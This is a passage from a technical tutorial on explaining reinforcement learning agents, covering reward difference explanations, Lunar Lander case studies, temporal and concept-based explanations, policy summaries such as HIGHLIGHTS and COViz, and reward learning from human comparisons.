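The procedure works because if the sum of the two largest advantages falls short, so does the sum of any other pair. Step 4 helps readers who wonder why punctuality alone isn't reason enough. If distance to pedestrians were the only disadvantage on the chart, punctuality would outweigh it by 6 to 5, and battery would seem unnecessary.

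The shuttle's explanation leaves out only one of the five bars. An explanation can leave out more when one advantage outweighs all the disadvantages combined, but then it can exaggerate the agent's preference. If the advantage is 10 and the disadvantages are 4, 3 and 2, the 10 is the only critical advantage. That makes v zero, so the largest disadvantage is enough for step 4, and the user sees 10 against 4 when the real margin is only 1. A designer can prevent this misreading by adding a bar for the sum of everything the explanation leaves out.

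A program that follows the procedure also needs a rule for when action 1 has no disadvantages. Juozapaitis and colleagues call both sets empty in that case, which tells the user that action 1 is better in every respect. Their formula, however, requires at least one advantage in the set of advantages, because d is 0 and the sum must be greater than d. Step 4 then fails because there are no disadvantages to find. It also fails when v equals d, as with advantages of +6 and +3 and a disadvantage of −6. It is simplest to check for both cases first and print "better or equal in every category" when there are no disadvantages. The researchers break ties between equally large differences by lexicographic order, so renaming a category can change which one the user sees.

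### An earlier, stricter version

*Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Khan, Poupart and Black, 2009) introduced the idea for planning programs that are given the odds of every outcome beforehand. One program recommended university courses, and another prompted people with dementia while they washed their hands. An explanation consisted of sentences stating how often the recommended action was likely to lead to a condition in the reward function.

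Their test for sufficiency is harder to pass. The recommended action has to beat every alternative, whereas a reward difference explanation compares it with only one. The test also assigns the worst possible reward to everything the explanation leaves out.

At the depot, a sentence about the delivery would not be enough. If the explanation didn't mention bumps, the method would count one on each of the two moves, worth −19 in total, and the lobby's value would fall to −2.9. A second sentence, on how often the robot moves without bumping into anyone, would restore the full 13.4, which beats the corridor. The explanation would not need a third sentence on the bumps that do happen, since these are already the worst case. The version by Juozapaitis and colleagues needs only one advantage here, delivery (3.42 against 2.70), and it shows the bumps as the critical disadvantage.

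Juozapaitis and colleagues object that the worst-case assumption makes explanations longer and has little to do with the agent, which chose based on its predictions. Khan and colleagues' explanations were still fairly short. In each of 382 randomly generated hand-washing situations, the explanation needed two to six of 19 possible sentences. For course advice, one sentence was enough in 134 cases and two in the other 48. Explanations needed more sentences when the second-best action was nearly as good as the best.

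The stricter test gives designers proof that an action is the best available, but users may care more about how it compares with one particular alternative. Khan and colleagues showed their course explanations to 37 students, who repeatedly asked to compare the recommended courses with the ones they preferred. The researchers then extended the program to fill in the same sentences for the student's own choice.

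### Three findings in Lunar Lander

Juozapaitis and colleagues tried their explanations on agents that had learned to play Lunar Lander. They split the game's reward into eight categories. Four covered crashing, landing safely, main engine fuel and side engine fuel. The other four were shaping rewards, which a designer adds to speed up learning, and covered the craft's angle, its speed, its distance from the landing pad and whether its legs touched the ground.

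When the agent was close to the pad, the critical reasons for its choice between firing its main engine and doing nothing were the shaping rewards for speed and distance. Crashing and landing hardly affected the choice, although one would expect the danger of a crash to decide it. The researchers found the same at most other points they examined.

Whether a developer should worry depends on how the hints work. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that a hint is harmless if it is a difference between scores of successive states. With Φ as the score, the hint for moving from s to s′ is

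γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Any other kind of hint may change which policy is best. Over a whole flight, hints of this form cancel out except for −Φ at the starting state, if the score is zero once the flight has ended. Both actions start from the same state, so the shaping bars in a reward difference explanation should be zero. If they are large, either the hints have a different form or the predictions are wrong.

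The hints in the game's public code, *lunar_lander.py*, don't quite have the safe form, because the code leaves out γ and, on the last step, replaces the whole reward, including the hints, with −100 or +100. Juozapaitis and colleagues modified the simulator slightly, so these details may differ in their version. A developer who saw these bars could correct the hints, retrain, and compare how often the old and new agents land safely. MO-Gymnasium's *MO-Lunar-Lander* is a ready-made version of the game with a split reward, but it puts all the hints into one category, so the bars would not show which hint was responsible.

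The crash bar may also be small because a single action barely affects whether the agent crashes. A reward difference explanation compares two actions for the current step and assumes the agent follows its usual policy afterwards. In the public code, a step lasts a fiftieth of a second, so an agent that leaves the engine off for one step can fire it at the next and still land safely. The crash values of the two actions are therefore almost equal, however large the penalty is. Before concluding that an agent disregards crashes, a developer should compare two actions in a state where a single step decides the outcome.

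**One agent crashed to avoid penalties.** The HRA agent never learned to land and instead flew out of the frame or toppled over. Shortly before one crash, the explanation showed that it preferred doing nothing because this avoided penalties for fuel, speed and instability. The drQ and SARSA agents learned from the same rewards and landed consistently, which suggests that HRA's learning rule caused the crashes. That rule calculates each penalty category as if the agent will always act to keep that one penalty low, and ending the flight quickly does this. A developer should replace the rule first. If the new agent still crashes, the developer can then reduce the fuel, speed and instability penalties or increase the one for crashing.

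**Impossible values came from an optimizer fault.** The HRA agent also predicted the impossible gain from the speed penalty, and the researchers traced this error to its optimizer, Adam. A program can check for such errors during training by testing the sign of the predicted value for every penalty category. But the developer first has to read the reward code, because a category with "penalty" in its name can give a positive reward. In *lunar_lander.py*, the speed hint is the change in a score, so the reward for slowing down is positive.

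If the sign is impossible, the optimizer is the next thing to examine. *Resetting the Optimizer in Deep RL* (2023) points out that Adam normally works towards one fixed target, while in reinforcement learning the target keeps changing as the agent learns. *Adam on Local Time* (2024) shows that these changes can cause large updates that persist for a long time, and proposes a variant of Adam that limits their size. An older remedy is to reset the optimizer's memory whenever the target changes. A developer could also build the network so that it cannot output penalty values above zero. This would stop the error from growing, but it would also remove the evidence that something was wrong.

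Comparisons of this kind have revealed faults in agents that play other games. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions* (Lin, Lam and Fern, 2020) extends the method to agents that predict quantities other than rewards, such as the damage each type of unit will do, and combine these predictions in a network. Because the network doesn't simply add the predictions, the researchers weight the differences between two actions' predictions so that they add up to the difference in Q-values. They then look for critical advantages as before, but leave out critical disadvantages.

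In one of Lin and colleagues' strategy games, the agent faced a large attack on its lower base. It had enough money to defend the base but added only one building there and lost. The explanation showed that the agent had put more weight on damage it expected to do later in the upper half of the map. Lin and colleagues concluded that the agent had probably never lost to such an attack in training, and suggested training it against more varied opponents.

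### What the differences leave out

These explanations don't show why the agent predicted a particular value. The robot's −2.70 for bumps might depend on the number of people in the lobby, the time of day or a smudge on its camera. For such questions, Kim and colleagues use a separate tool that estimates how much each input contributed to an action. They applied it to an agent that uses two pumps to control the water levels in two tanks, and found that each pump responded mostly to the error in a different tank.

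A category value also combines a reward's size, probability and delay. The −2.70 stands for a 30% chance of a bump on the second move. A bump that was sure to happen about twelve moves later would produce nearly the same number (0.9¹² × −10 = −2.82), but a building manager might accept one and not the other.

The bars also do not show how far the agent's estimates can be trusted, and the minimal sufficient explanation can change abruptly when an estimate is slightly off. If the shuttle's advantage in punctuality were 7.1 instead of 6, punctuality alone would outweigh the total disadvantage of 7, and battery and noise would both disappear from the explanation. A developer can test how stable an explanation is by training several agents from different random starting points and checking whether their explanations cite the same reasons, although all the agents may share the same error.

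Finally, people often want to compare whole courses of action. A question such as "Why not keep the engine off?" covers many steps, so the difference for a single step isn't enough to answer it. Kim and colleagues let a user keep an alternative action in place for a chosen period, or describe a different manner of acting, such as "more conservative", and then simulate the result. At one point in their simulation, the target level for one water tank changed, and the water level at first moved away from the target. Doing the opposite of what the agent did fixed this at once, but it worsened the same problem in the other tank and made control poorer overall.

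### Showing when the reward will arrive

Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, split the Q-value by time. Their example is a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With γ at 0.95, flying up has a Q-value of 3.26 and flying down has 3.52. Temporal reward decomposition replaces each total with a list of the discounted rewards expected at each step:

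| Route | Now | +1 | +2 | +3 | +4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |

Both routes earn 4 points before discounting, and the drone flies down only because the coins come sooner. Splitting the reward into "coins" and "treasure" would have shown that the routes lead to different kinds of reward, but not that timing determined the choice.

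To produce such a list, the agent's network needs one output for each of the next N steps and one more for everything after that. Training shifts predictions along by one place, so the reward the agent predicts two steps from now should equal γ times the reward it will predict one step ahead after its next move. The first output is trained on the reward the agent receives. As in drQ, all outputs are trained as if the agent will next take the action with the highest total, so the list adds up to the ordinary Q-value. For long tasks, each output can cover several steps. Six outputs of five steps each reach as far ahead as thirty single-step outputs, but with less detail.

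Towers and colleagues took agents already trained on three Atari games and trained new ones to imitate them while learning the longer output. The new agents scored about as well as the old ones, or slightly better, and training ran about 10% slower. In the shooting game Space Invaders, the predictions showed a reward every eight or nine steps, which matches how often the agent can hit something. The nearest rewards appeared as sharp peaks, while later ones were spread over several steps because their timing was less certain.

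Subtracting one action's list from another's gives a reward difference explanation over time. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the difference between firing and waiting had one spike in favour of firing, then one in favour of waiting, and was close to zero after that, because waiting would only have delayed the same reward.

The height of a peak can be read as a probability only if every reward is either 0 or 1. Otherwise, an expected reward of 0.5 may mean a certain reward of 0.5 or a 50% chance of 1. The list may also end too early. These agents predicted 40 steps with a γ of 0.99, which puts about two thirds of the total discount weight beyond step 40, so a chart should also include the last output. When Towers and colleagues later tested written summaries of such predictions, users identified an agent's goal 34.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

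The list shows when a reward will come but not what it is for. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) splits the value by both step and category. It also predicts the probability of named events at each future step. If each event has a fixed reward, multiplying each probability by its reward and adding the results gives the expected reward for that step, so the same predictions can be used for both charts.

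They tested this on a simulated taxi that must collect and deliver a passenger without running out of fuel. Traffic holds it up on one move in ten, which wastes a unit of fuel. With 10 units in the tank, the charts showed the taxi going straight for the passenger and finishing after about ten steps. With 9 units, it would most likely refuel first and collect the passenger from step 18 on. An operator could see the taxi's threshold for refuelling by comparing the two charts.

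In another state, the taxi preferred going south to going east. Going south would probably deliver the passenger at step 7, but it also had about a 50% chance of running out of fuel at step 6. Going east meant a long detour to refuel, with a comparable risk of running out eventually. The taxi went south because the detour carried a larger penalty, but someone who saw only the higher Q-value might well have assumed that south was safe.

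Ruggeri and colleagues compared their predictions with exact calculations, and the typical error was below three percentage points. However, the predicted probability of a successful drop-off was off by as much as 44 points for actions the taxi would not have chosen, compared with 12 points for the chosen ones. This is a serious weakness because every comparison needs a prediction for a rejected action, and the charts don't show how far off it might be. The researchers leave confidence intervals to future work.

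## Describing situations and choosing which ones to show

The taxi's charts are easy to follow because its state can be described simply, as nine units of fuel, a passenger waiting and a position on a map. Many agents work from input that is hard for people to interpret. Septon and colleagues trained a highway agent that receives a five-by-five array of numbers and a Ms. Pacman agent that receives processed pixels. A preference between two actions holds in a particular state, so users who can't recognise the state don't know when the preference applies.

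A situation description replaces the agent's raw input with terms a person would use. Some agents compute their decisions from these terms. More often, the designer adds the description afterwards, so it can be wrong without affecting the agent's behavior.

### Turning predicates into sentences

A predicate is a yes-or-no statement about a state, such as "the lobby is crowded". A programmer can write this one as a function that counts the people in the camera image and returns "yes" if there are more than five. *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) presents a system that uses predicates to describe a robot's policy and answer questions from the people who work with the robot. The system handles hand-written controllers as well as agents that learned with a table or a neural network.

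Suppose the delivery robot's designer writes three predicates: the lobby is crowded, the robot has a parcel, and it is dark outside. These allow eight descriptions of the depot. In the log, the robot takes the service corridor under two of them, "crowded, parcel, dark" and "crowded, parcel, light". The two differ only in whether it is dark, so the program can drop that predicate and produce the explanation "I take the service corridor when the lobby is crowded and I have a parcel." Repeated merging turns a long list of states into a short formula.

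The robot never receives the predicates, so this description is fitted afterwards. A designer can test it on a new log by comparing how often the robot takes the corridor when the description applies and when it doesn't. If the robot takes both routes in situations that fit the same description, the predicates probably miss something it responds to. Only the building manager can say whether five people count as a crowd, because the log doesn't show that.

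### Classifiers for states and outcomes

The overview gets long in larger problems, since ten predicates allow 1,024 descriptions. Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018) made this objection in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, and added that such sentences describe what the agent does but not why. They therefore describe the consequences of actions as well as the states.

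In the example, an agent walks across a grid from the bottom left to the top right, past a forest, some traps and a monster. The raw state holds the agent's coordinates and the contents of the neighbouring squares. One set of classifiers, which are programs that learn from examples to answer a question, detects whether the agent is next to a wall, a trap or the monster. Another set predicts the outcome of an action, such as reaching the goal or ending up in the forest, and the designer marks each outcome as good or bad. The classifiers can learn while the agent explores, but the agent's training doesn't use them.

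To explain a policy, the program simulates the next few moves, translates every state and outcome, and fills in a template. The user reads which action the agent will mostly take, which situations it will meet, and what good and bad outcomes will follow. The simplest version simulates only the most probable result of each move, so it can leave out an outcome that is less likely but important. For example, the delivery robot's most probable trip through the lobby contains no bump, so the user would read only about a quick delivery. A designer can avoid this by printing the outcome probabilities or by simulating many trips.

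The method also answers questions like "Why do you go up and then right, instead of right until you reach the wall and then up?" It adds a bonus to the Q-values of the actions the user suggested:

Q_foil(s, a) = Q(s, a) + bonus(s, a)

An agent that acts on these new values follows the suggestion near its current state and gradually returns to its usual policy further away. The bonus is multiplied by exp(−(d/σ)²), where d is the distance from the current state and σ is a setting. At a distance of σ, 37% of the bonus is left, and at 2σ about 2%. The program simulates both policies and lists the consequences that occur under only one of them.

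Implementing this requires a change to the published formula for the bonus. At the depot, the robot will take the corridor only if the bonus is more than 2.26, the gap between the two Q-values. The formula instead subtracts the immediate reward of the agent's action from that of the user's action. Both rewards are −1 here, so the bonus is zero and the robot would still go through the lobby. When the user's action has the lower immediate reward, the bonus becomes a penalty. A bonus equal to the gap in Q-values plus a small margin would do what van der Waa and colleagues intended.

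A pilot survey of 82 people found that they preferred explanations of whole policies to explanations of single actions, but van der Waa and colleagues report no test of the classifiers' accuracy. If a classifier fails to detect a trap that the agent avoids, the explanation gives no reason for the detour. A designer should measure each classifier's errors on held-out states whose correct labels are known. These should include states on routes the agent rejects, because every comparison describes a rejected route.

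### Concepts that users name

All of these descriptions use the designer's words. Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Gap*, instead collected words from people who had played the game. They defined a concept as a fact about the state that a user considers relevant, and trained a classifier for each one on positive and negative examples.

An explanation starts when a user proposes a different plan. In the platform game Montezuma's Revenge, the agent plans to climb down, jump over a skull and fetch a key, at a total cost of 20. A user may ask why it doesn't walk left instead, and the answer is that moving left requires the concept "skull not on left", which is false in that state. In a modified version with an attack action, a user may ask why the agent doesn't attack the skull, and the answer is that attacking with the skull on the left costs at least 500.

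The program finds a missing requirement by experiment:

1. List every concept that is absent in the state where the user's action failed.
2. Sample nearby states and try the same action in each.
3. Whenever the action works, cross off the concepts that are absent there too, since the action evidently doesn't need them.
4. Report a concept that is still on the list.

If the list becomes empty, the users' vocabulary can't explain the failure, and the program reports this instead of giving a false reason. For costs, it looks for the lowest cost observed for an action when certain concepts were present. It adds up these minimum costs along the user's plan until the total exceeds the cost of the agent's plan.

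Sreedharan and colleagues tested this on Montezuma's Revenge and on two variants of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Six graduate students supplied 25 concepts for one Sokoban variant, and seven supplied 38 for the other. The researchers kept the 18 and 32 concepts, respectively, that came up most often in the game and added the negation of each. The classifiers were right more than 99% of the time in all three games.

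Even so, a classifier that is right 99.5% of the time makes two or three mistakes in 500 sampled states, and a single mistake in step 3 can eliminate the correct concept. The full method therefore keeps a probability for each concept and eliminates a concept only when its probability falls below a threshold, which was 0.01 in the experiments. The probability rises faster for rarer concepts. If a concept is present in 10% of all states, finding it in a state where the action works is strong evidence that it is the right one. With a perfect classifier, a concept present in 90% of states would have to be found in 22 such states to provide equally strong evidence. The program identified the right concept in every test, but its confidence was only 0.51 for one very common concept.

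These explanations also seem to help people with the task. Students who saw them finished a Sokoban puzzle in 44 seconds on average, compared with 134 seconds for students who saw heat maps of the screen. But the concepts are fitted afterwards, and they describe the rules of the game as the agent's model represents them. An agent that jumps over the skull out of habit would get the same explanation as one that predicts the collision.

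A classifier can also learn the wrong thing under the right name. Lage and Doshi-Velez (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Concept-Based Models with Human Feedback*, avoid this by making each concept a list that people can read. Their model isn't a reinforcement learning agent. It predicts a yes-or-no label from tables of counts, such as the codes in a patient's medical record. A concept is present if at least one feature on its list is:

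concept j = 1 if any feature on list j occurs, otherwise 0

The user starts each concept's list with one feature, and the program proposes others that would improve the predictions and that the user is likely to accept. A clinician would accept "generalized anxiety" for the concept "anxiety" but reject "other insomnia", even if it improved the predictions. The model then computes its prediction from the concepts alone, so here the description is part of the decision. The description's accuracy doesn't need to be checked on a separate test set because the user has approved every entry, although Lage and Doshi-Velez tested the procedure with simulated users. A designer could similarly define "busy" for the delivery robot as a list of sensor readings. But if the robot had already learned to act on its raw input, the list would just be another description fitted afterwards.

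### From pixels to objects

A robot's actions can be as hard to interpret as its states. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023) studies robots that learn from images and act by choosing a pixel. The robot has one map per reward category, with a Q-value for every pixel, and it chooses the pixel with the highest total across the maps. The pixel's coordinates would not explain the choice to a user, so the method looks up which object is there and what its visible properties are. It does the same for the pixel with the highest Q-value in each category's map, then uses a sentence template to compare the objects.

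The robot uses the maps, but not the object names, to make its decision. If the recognition program mistakes a red block for an orange one, the robot still picks up the same block and only the explanation is wrong, so a designer needs to compare the names with scenes that people have labelled. The method's simplest explanation names the category with the highest value at the chosen pixel as the main contributor, but that category may have had no influence on the choice, like the −5 for doors in the delivery robot's building.

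### Embedded self-prediction

Lin and colleagues build the description into the agent, a method they call embedded self-prediction. The designer chooses features of the agent's future that people understand, the agent learns to predict them, and it computes its Q-values only from these predictions.

The agent has two networks. The first takes a state and an action and predicts a kind of Q-value for every feature, with the feature, such as fuel use or a change in altitude, in place of the reward. If F is the list of features and Q_F the list of predictions, then

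Q_F(s, a) = expected value of F₁ + γF₂ + γ²F₃ + …

The second network, the combining function C, turns the list into a single number, and the agent picks the action for which it is highest:

Q(s, a) = C(Q_F(s, a))

Reward decomposition is the special case in which the features are the reward categories and C adds them up. The general version also works when the reward has only one category. In Cart Pole, an agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it, and the reward is 1 for every step until the pole falls or the cart leaves the track. Reward bars would show only one bar, labelled "time". With embedded self-prediction, the agent can compare actions by how long the pole will stay upright and how long the cart will stay away from the edge.

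**Training.** After each move the agent stores the reward r and the feature values F. It then finds the action a′ with the highest Q-value in the next state s′ and moves both networks towards their targets:

- feature predictions: F + γ × Q_F(s′, a′)
- combined value: r + β × Q(s′, a′)

Here β is the discount factor for rewards, which may differ from γ. As in drQ, every prediction assumes the agent takes the action it would actually choose. The second update changes only the combining function and treats the predictions as fixed input. Otherwise, training could improve the Q-values by distorting the predictions, and a bar labelled "fuel" would gradually stop representing fuel.

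The predictions and the policy depend on each other. Lin and colleagues handle this by computing the targets from copies of the networks that they update only occasionally. For a version with tables, they prove that the agent reaches the best policy and that its predictions come as close as desired to the correct ones, provided that the copies stay fixed for long enough. The features must also be rich enough that two situations with the same predictions never need different Q-values. The proof doesn't extend to neural networks.

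**From predictions to reasons.** A difference in predictions isn't yet a reason, because the combining function may hardly respond to it. Lin and colleagues calculate each feature's contribution with a method called integrated gradients. It moves in a straight line from the rejected action's predictions to the chosen action's and averages the slope of C along the way:

contribution of feature i = difference in prediction i × average slope of C for feature i

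Suppose a robot's combining function is 30 − m − 2b², where m is the predicted number of moves and b the predicted number of bumps. The lobby takes 4 moves with 2 bumps and is worth 18. The corridor takes 10 moves without bumps and is worth 20. The slope for moves is −1, so the 6 extra moves contribute −6. The slope for bumps is −4b, which goes from −8 to 0 along the straight line from the lobby to the corridor and averages −4, so 2 fewer bumps contribute +8. The contributions add up to 2, the difference in value between the corridor and the lobby.

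One weakness is that the line passes through points that match no available route, such as 7 moves and 1 bump. A network may give odd outputs at such points, and the averages would include those outputs.

Lin and colleagues suggest starting with variables the simulator already provides when choosing features. Some features describe how the task ends, such as whether the spacecraft lands safely. Others describe what happens before that, either by recording a 1 for each step spent in a meaningful range or by recording how much a variable changes from one step to the next. A chart should explain the discounting, because with γ at 0.9, a cart that stays in the safe range forever has a prediction of 10, which a reader could easily mistake for ten steps.

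In Lunar Lander and Cart Pole, these agents learned about as well as ordinary ones. In the strategy game Tug of War, an agent with 17 features won almost every game against its training opponent. An otherwise identical network, which also had to pass its information through 17 numbers but wasn't trained on the features, never learned to play. Lin and colleagues suspect that the bottleneck was too narrow, so the named features seem to have made it possible for the agent to learn here, as well as making it easier to understand. An agent with 131 features also learned, but less steadily.

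Because the Q-values come from the predictions, the description is always consistent with the decision, but it can still be wrong about the future. To check the predictions, Lin and colleagues let the agent play at intervals during training, took states from these games, simulated every available action many times and compared the results with the predictions. By the end of training, the errors were small in all three games. In Cart Pole they rose at first, because an untrained agent always fails quickly, which makes its future easy to predict.

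This check is better than most because it includes rejected actions, but it covers only the kinds of states that the agent visits. One of the Cart Pole examples shows why this limit matters. With the cart near the right edge, the agent pushed left, and the explanation cited the cart's position. Lin and colleagues then mirrored the state by reversing the sign of every input. The agent should have pushed right, but it pushed left again, towards the nearer edge, and the explanation cited the pole's angle. The agent had apparently seen few such situations in training. Mirroring a state takes almost no effort, and developers can use it on any task with this kind of symmetry.

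In Lunar Lander, the explanations agreed with common sense. The craft was falling fast and turning clockwise, and the agent fired its main engine. It preferred this to doing nothing because of the craft's speed. It also preferred the main engine to the left one because the left engine would have made the craft turn faster, reducing the chance of a safe landing. The main engine was only slightly ahead of the right one, because of distance and the right leg. This comparison could just as well have gone the other way, so a user should see the small total difference next to the reasons.

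### Picking the important moments

Describing one state well leaves thousands of others unexplained. Users are unlikely to watch a week of robot footage, most of which would show an empty corridor. A policy summary therefore shows a small selection of situations, and the designer needs a rule for choosing them.

The best-known rule comes from Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*. A state is important if the choice of action makes a large difference there:

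I(s) = highest Q-value in s − lowest Q-value in s

Amir and Amir's program runs the agent in a simulator and calculates the importance of the state at every step. It adds states to the summary until the summary is full, then replaces the least important one whenever it finds a more important state. The summary shows each state with the moments around it, because a single frame seldom shows what the agent is doing. For Ms. Pacman, Amir and Amir ran 50 games and kept five clips of 40 states each, with 10 of the 40 following the important state. After choosing a state, the program ignored the next 50 so that clips wouldn't overlap.

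A summary of five clips can still show five nearly identical escapes from a ghost. A second version, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new state with the most similar state in the summary instead of the least important one, and replaces that similar state only if the new one is more important. This can keep a less important but different situation in the summary. The result can depend on the order in which situations arise, since the program compares each one only with what the summary contains at that moment.

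Septon and colleagues used the original formula for their highway agents but changed it for Ms. Pacman:

I(s) = highest Q-value in s − second-highest Q-value in s

The game accepts nine actions, and the diagonal ones only duplicate movements to the sides. The agents often ignored these redundant actions and gave them low Q-values, so the worst action was no guide to what was at stake. The two formulas can select quite different moments, as these invented values for a delivery robot show:

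| Situation | Best | Second-best | Worst | Best − worst | Best − second-best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top of a staircase | 14.0 | 13.8 | −40.0 | 54.0 | 0.2 |
| Depot, crowded lobby | 13.0 | 9.0 | 8.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Empty corridor | 12.0 | 11.9 | 11.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

If there is room for only one clip, the first formula selects the staircase, because driving down it would be a disaster. The clip shows the robot rolling past some stairs, which is reassuring but reveals little about its preferences. The second formula selects the depot, where the robot gives up one thing to get another. However, it can miss dangerous situations, because the difference is close to zero when two actions lead equally well out of danger, however bad all the others are. The second formula is usually the better choice for questions about trade-offs, and the first for questions about safety.

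The simplest alternative is frequency sampling, which picks moments from the recordings at random, so common situations are more likely to appear. The user gets a fair picture of an ordinary day. But if crowded lobbies make up 1% of the recording, a summary of five random moments will omit them 95% of the time. Because random summaries vary, Septon and colleagues made ten for each highway agent and divided them among the participants. HIGHLIGHTS instead makes rare situations look common. A user who sees five narrow escapes may conclude that the robot has one every few minutes, so Amir and Amir recommend telling users how likely each situation is. In their experiments, people who saw HIGHLIGHTS clips were better at picking the stronger of two agents than people who saw random ones.

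Both formulas rely on the agent's own Q-values. A robot that has never fallen down a staircase may rate all its actions there about equally, so the summary leaves out a place where the robot needs supervision. Amir and Amir suggest combining the judgements of several agents. The formulas also need a Q-value for every action, which many current agents don't compute.

*Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) argues that moments with large differences in value mostly show the agent at its best, and adds other criteria for choosing moments. HIGHLIGHTS is still a common baseline. *From Actions to Words* (2025), which summarises policies in text, compares against it in its user study.

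### Showing the road not taken

A clip of an important moment shows what the agent did, but the user has to guess what it gave up. Similarly, *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that separate HIGHLIGHTS summaries of two agents may show them in different situations, so the user can't see what one would have done in the other's place. Its method finds states in which the two agents disagree and shows how each would continue.

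Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, apply this idea to a single agent and its own second choice. Their method, COViz, works as follows:

1. Run the agent in a simulator. In each state, find the actions with the highest and second-highest Q-values.
2. Save the simulator's state and force the agent to take the second-best action.
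3. Let the agent follow its usual policy from there, and record seven steps.
4. Restore the saved state, take the action the agent preferred, and carry on to the next state.
5. After the run, match each recorded alternative with what the agent really did from the same state.
6. Show both futures in one video.

In the highway simulator, the agent's car is green, and a red rectangle splits off to show where the car would have been after a different action. Amitai and colleagues chose the second-best action because it is the most likely alternative, but the program can also force the worst action or one that the user picks. The video has to be long enough for the two outcomes to diverge, but short enough that later decisions don't influence the result more than the one in question. In the written description, the agent follows its policy for seven steps after the forced action, while the pseudocode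 counts the forced action as the first of the seven.

The method needs no classifiers or named concepts, because the user recognises the situation by looking at it. This works for roads and mazes but not for a controller of water tanks. The video depends on the simulator rather than on the agent's predictions, so those predictions don't have to be right. It also depends on chance. A single recording of the delivery robot crossing the lobby would have a 70% chance of showing no bump.

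COViz forces only one action, and the agent is free to undo it. A car forced to change lanes can change back at the next step, which makes the futures with and without the forced action almost identical. Amitai and colleagues ran into this problem when they selected states by the difference in Q-values, as HIGHLIGHTS does. In those states, the agents had a strong incentive to return to their original path and did so after a single deviation. The problem is less serious in tasks where an action can't be undone, such as when a car misses its exit or a robot drops a parcel.

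They therefore ranked states by how far apart the two futures end up:

I(s) = |V(last state of the real future) − V(last state of the alternative)|

V is the reward the agent expects from a state onwards. The program ran 200 simulated drives and selected the four states with the highest scores for each agent, allowing any two clips to share at most five states. This filters out many of the pairs in which nothing happens, but the formula ignores everything before the last state. If the alternative makes the delivery robot bump into someone and then brings it back to the same spot, the score is zero, although the robot lost at least 10 on the detour. The formula can also exaggerate the difference between two routes. Three moves after leaving the depot, the robot that took the lobby has finished and expects no further reward, while the one in the corridor is a move away from the recipient and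 expects 19. The score is then 19, although the routes differ by only 2.26. A designer could correct both errors by adding the discounted rewards along the way and discounting V to match.

Amitai and colleagues suggest that future versions force a whole sequence of actions for agents that can easily turn back. One way to do this is to add a bonus to the user's suggested actions, as van der Waa and colleagues do, so that the agent stays on the alternative course for a while before it returns to its own policy.

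*What Did You Think Would Happen?* compares the same two actions without a video. Its agents learn which states they expect to visit, and the method draws one map for the best action and another for the second-best. Subtracting one map from the other shows where the expected futures differ. For a simulated taxi, one pair of maps revealed two equally good routes, and another showed that the second-best action would have left the taxi stuck. The maps show what the agent expects, even when it is mistaken, so they are more useful to a developer looking for an error than to a passenger. The maps are exact only for agents that learn with a table.

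Neither the maps nor the videos show what the agent values in the future it chose. Amitai and colleagues therefore display the video together with the reward bars for both actions, and in their experiments users judged the agents' preferences best when they had both the video and the bars. Combining them requires a careful layout because the bars change with every state. For this reason, Septon and colleagues showed still images next to their bars, which left out the moments before and after.

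## Explaining a reward learned from human feedback

Reward bars require a reward that is written in separate parts. A reward learned from people's judgements may instead be a single network with no parts to display. The designer can choose a readable form for the reward before fitting it, or fit it without that constraint and then investigate what it responds to. Either way, the explanation describes an estimate of what people want, and that estimate can be wrong even if the explanation describes it accurately.

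### Fitting a reward to comparisons

Most methods use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by pairwise comparison. It turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers A to B:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

When two options have equal reward scores, a person is predicted to choose either one with 50% probability. A lead of 1 raises the probability of choosing the higher-scoring option to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. Fitting the reward means adjusting it to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

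Suppose a program is learning the delivery robot's reward and starts with a guess of −0.5 per move and −1 per bump. Clip A shows four moves without a bump, and clip B shows two moves and one bump. Both score −2, so the model gives each a 50% chance. A person picks A. The program then changes each weight in proportion to the difference between the clips and to how unexpected the choice was:

new weight = old weight + α × (1 − P) × (amount in A − amount in B)

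With α at 0.2, the weight for moves changes from −0.5 to −0.3 and the weight for bumps from −1 to −1.1. Clip A now scores −1.2 and clip B −1.7, which raises the probability of the person's choice to 62%. The person may have been thinking only of the bump, but the choice also reduced the penalty for moves. Comparing a short trip with a long one, both without bumps, would help correct this.

Comparisons can't determine everything about the reward, however many people make. The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes no prediction. In a language model's training data, both answers in a comparison respond to the same prompt, so even adding a different bonus for each prompt changes no prediction. A score of 4.8 therefore means little unless the user also sees the score of another answer to that prompt. If all the clips have the same length, adding the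 same extra reward to every step also leaves the predictions unchanged, even though it can make a robot circle an empty corridor forever.

### Many rewards behind the same behaviour

More serious ambiguities arise when two things always occur together in the data. Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, in *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment*, describe a car that learns from recordings in which the driver always stops for a person walking dogs. No recording shows a dog alone. The learned reward might favour stopping for pedestrians, for pedestrians with dogs, for pedestrians or dogs, or for any object, including a plastic bag. All four fit the recordings equally well. The designer intended the car to stop for pedestrians or dogs, but a car that learned to stop for pedestrians with dogs might not stop for a stray dog. More recordings from the same streets may not help, since stray dogs are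 rare there.

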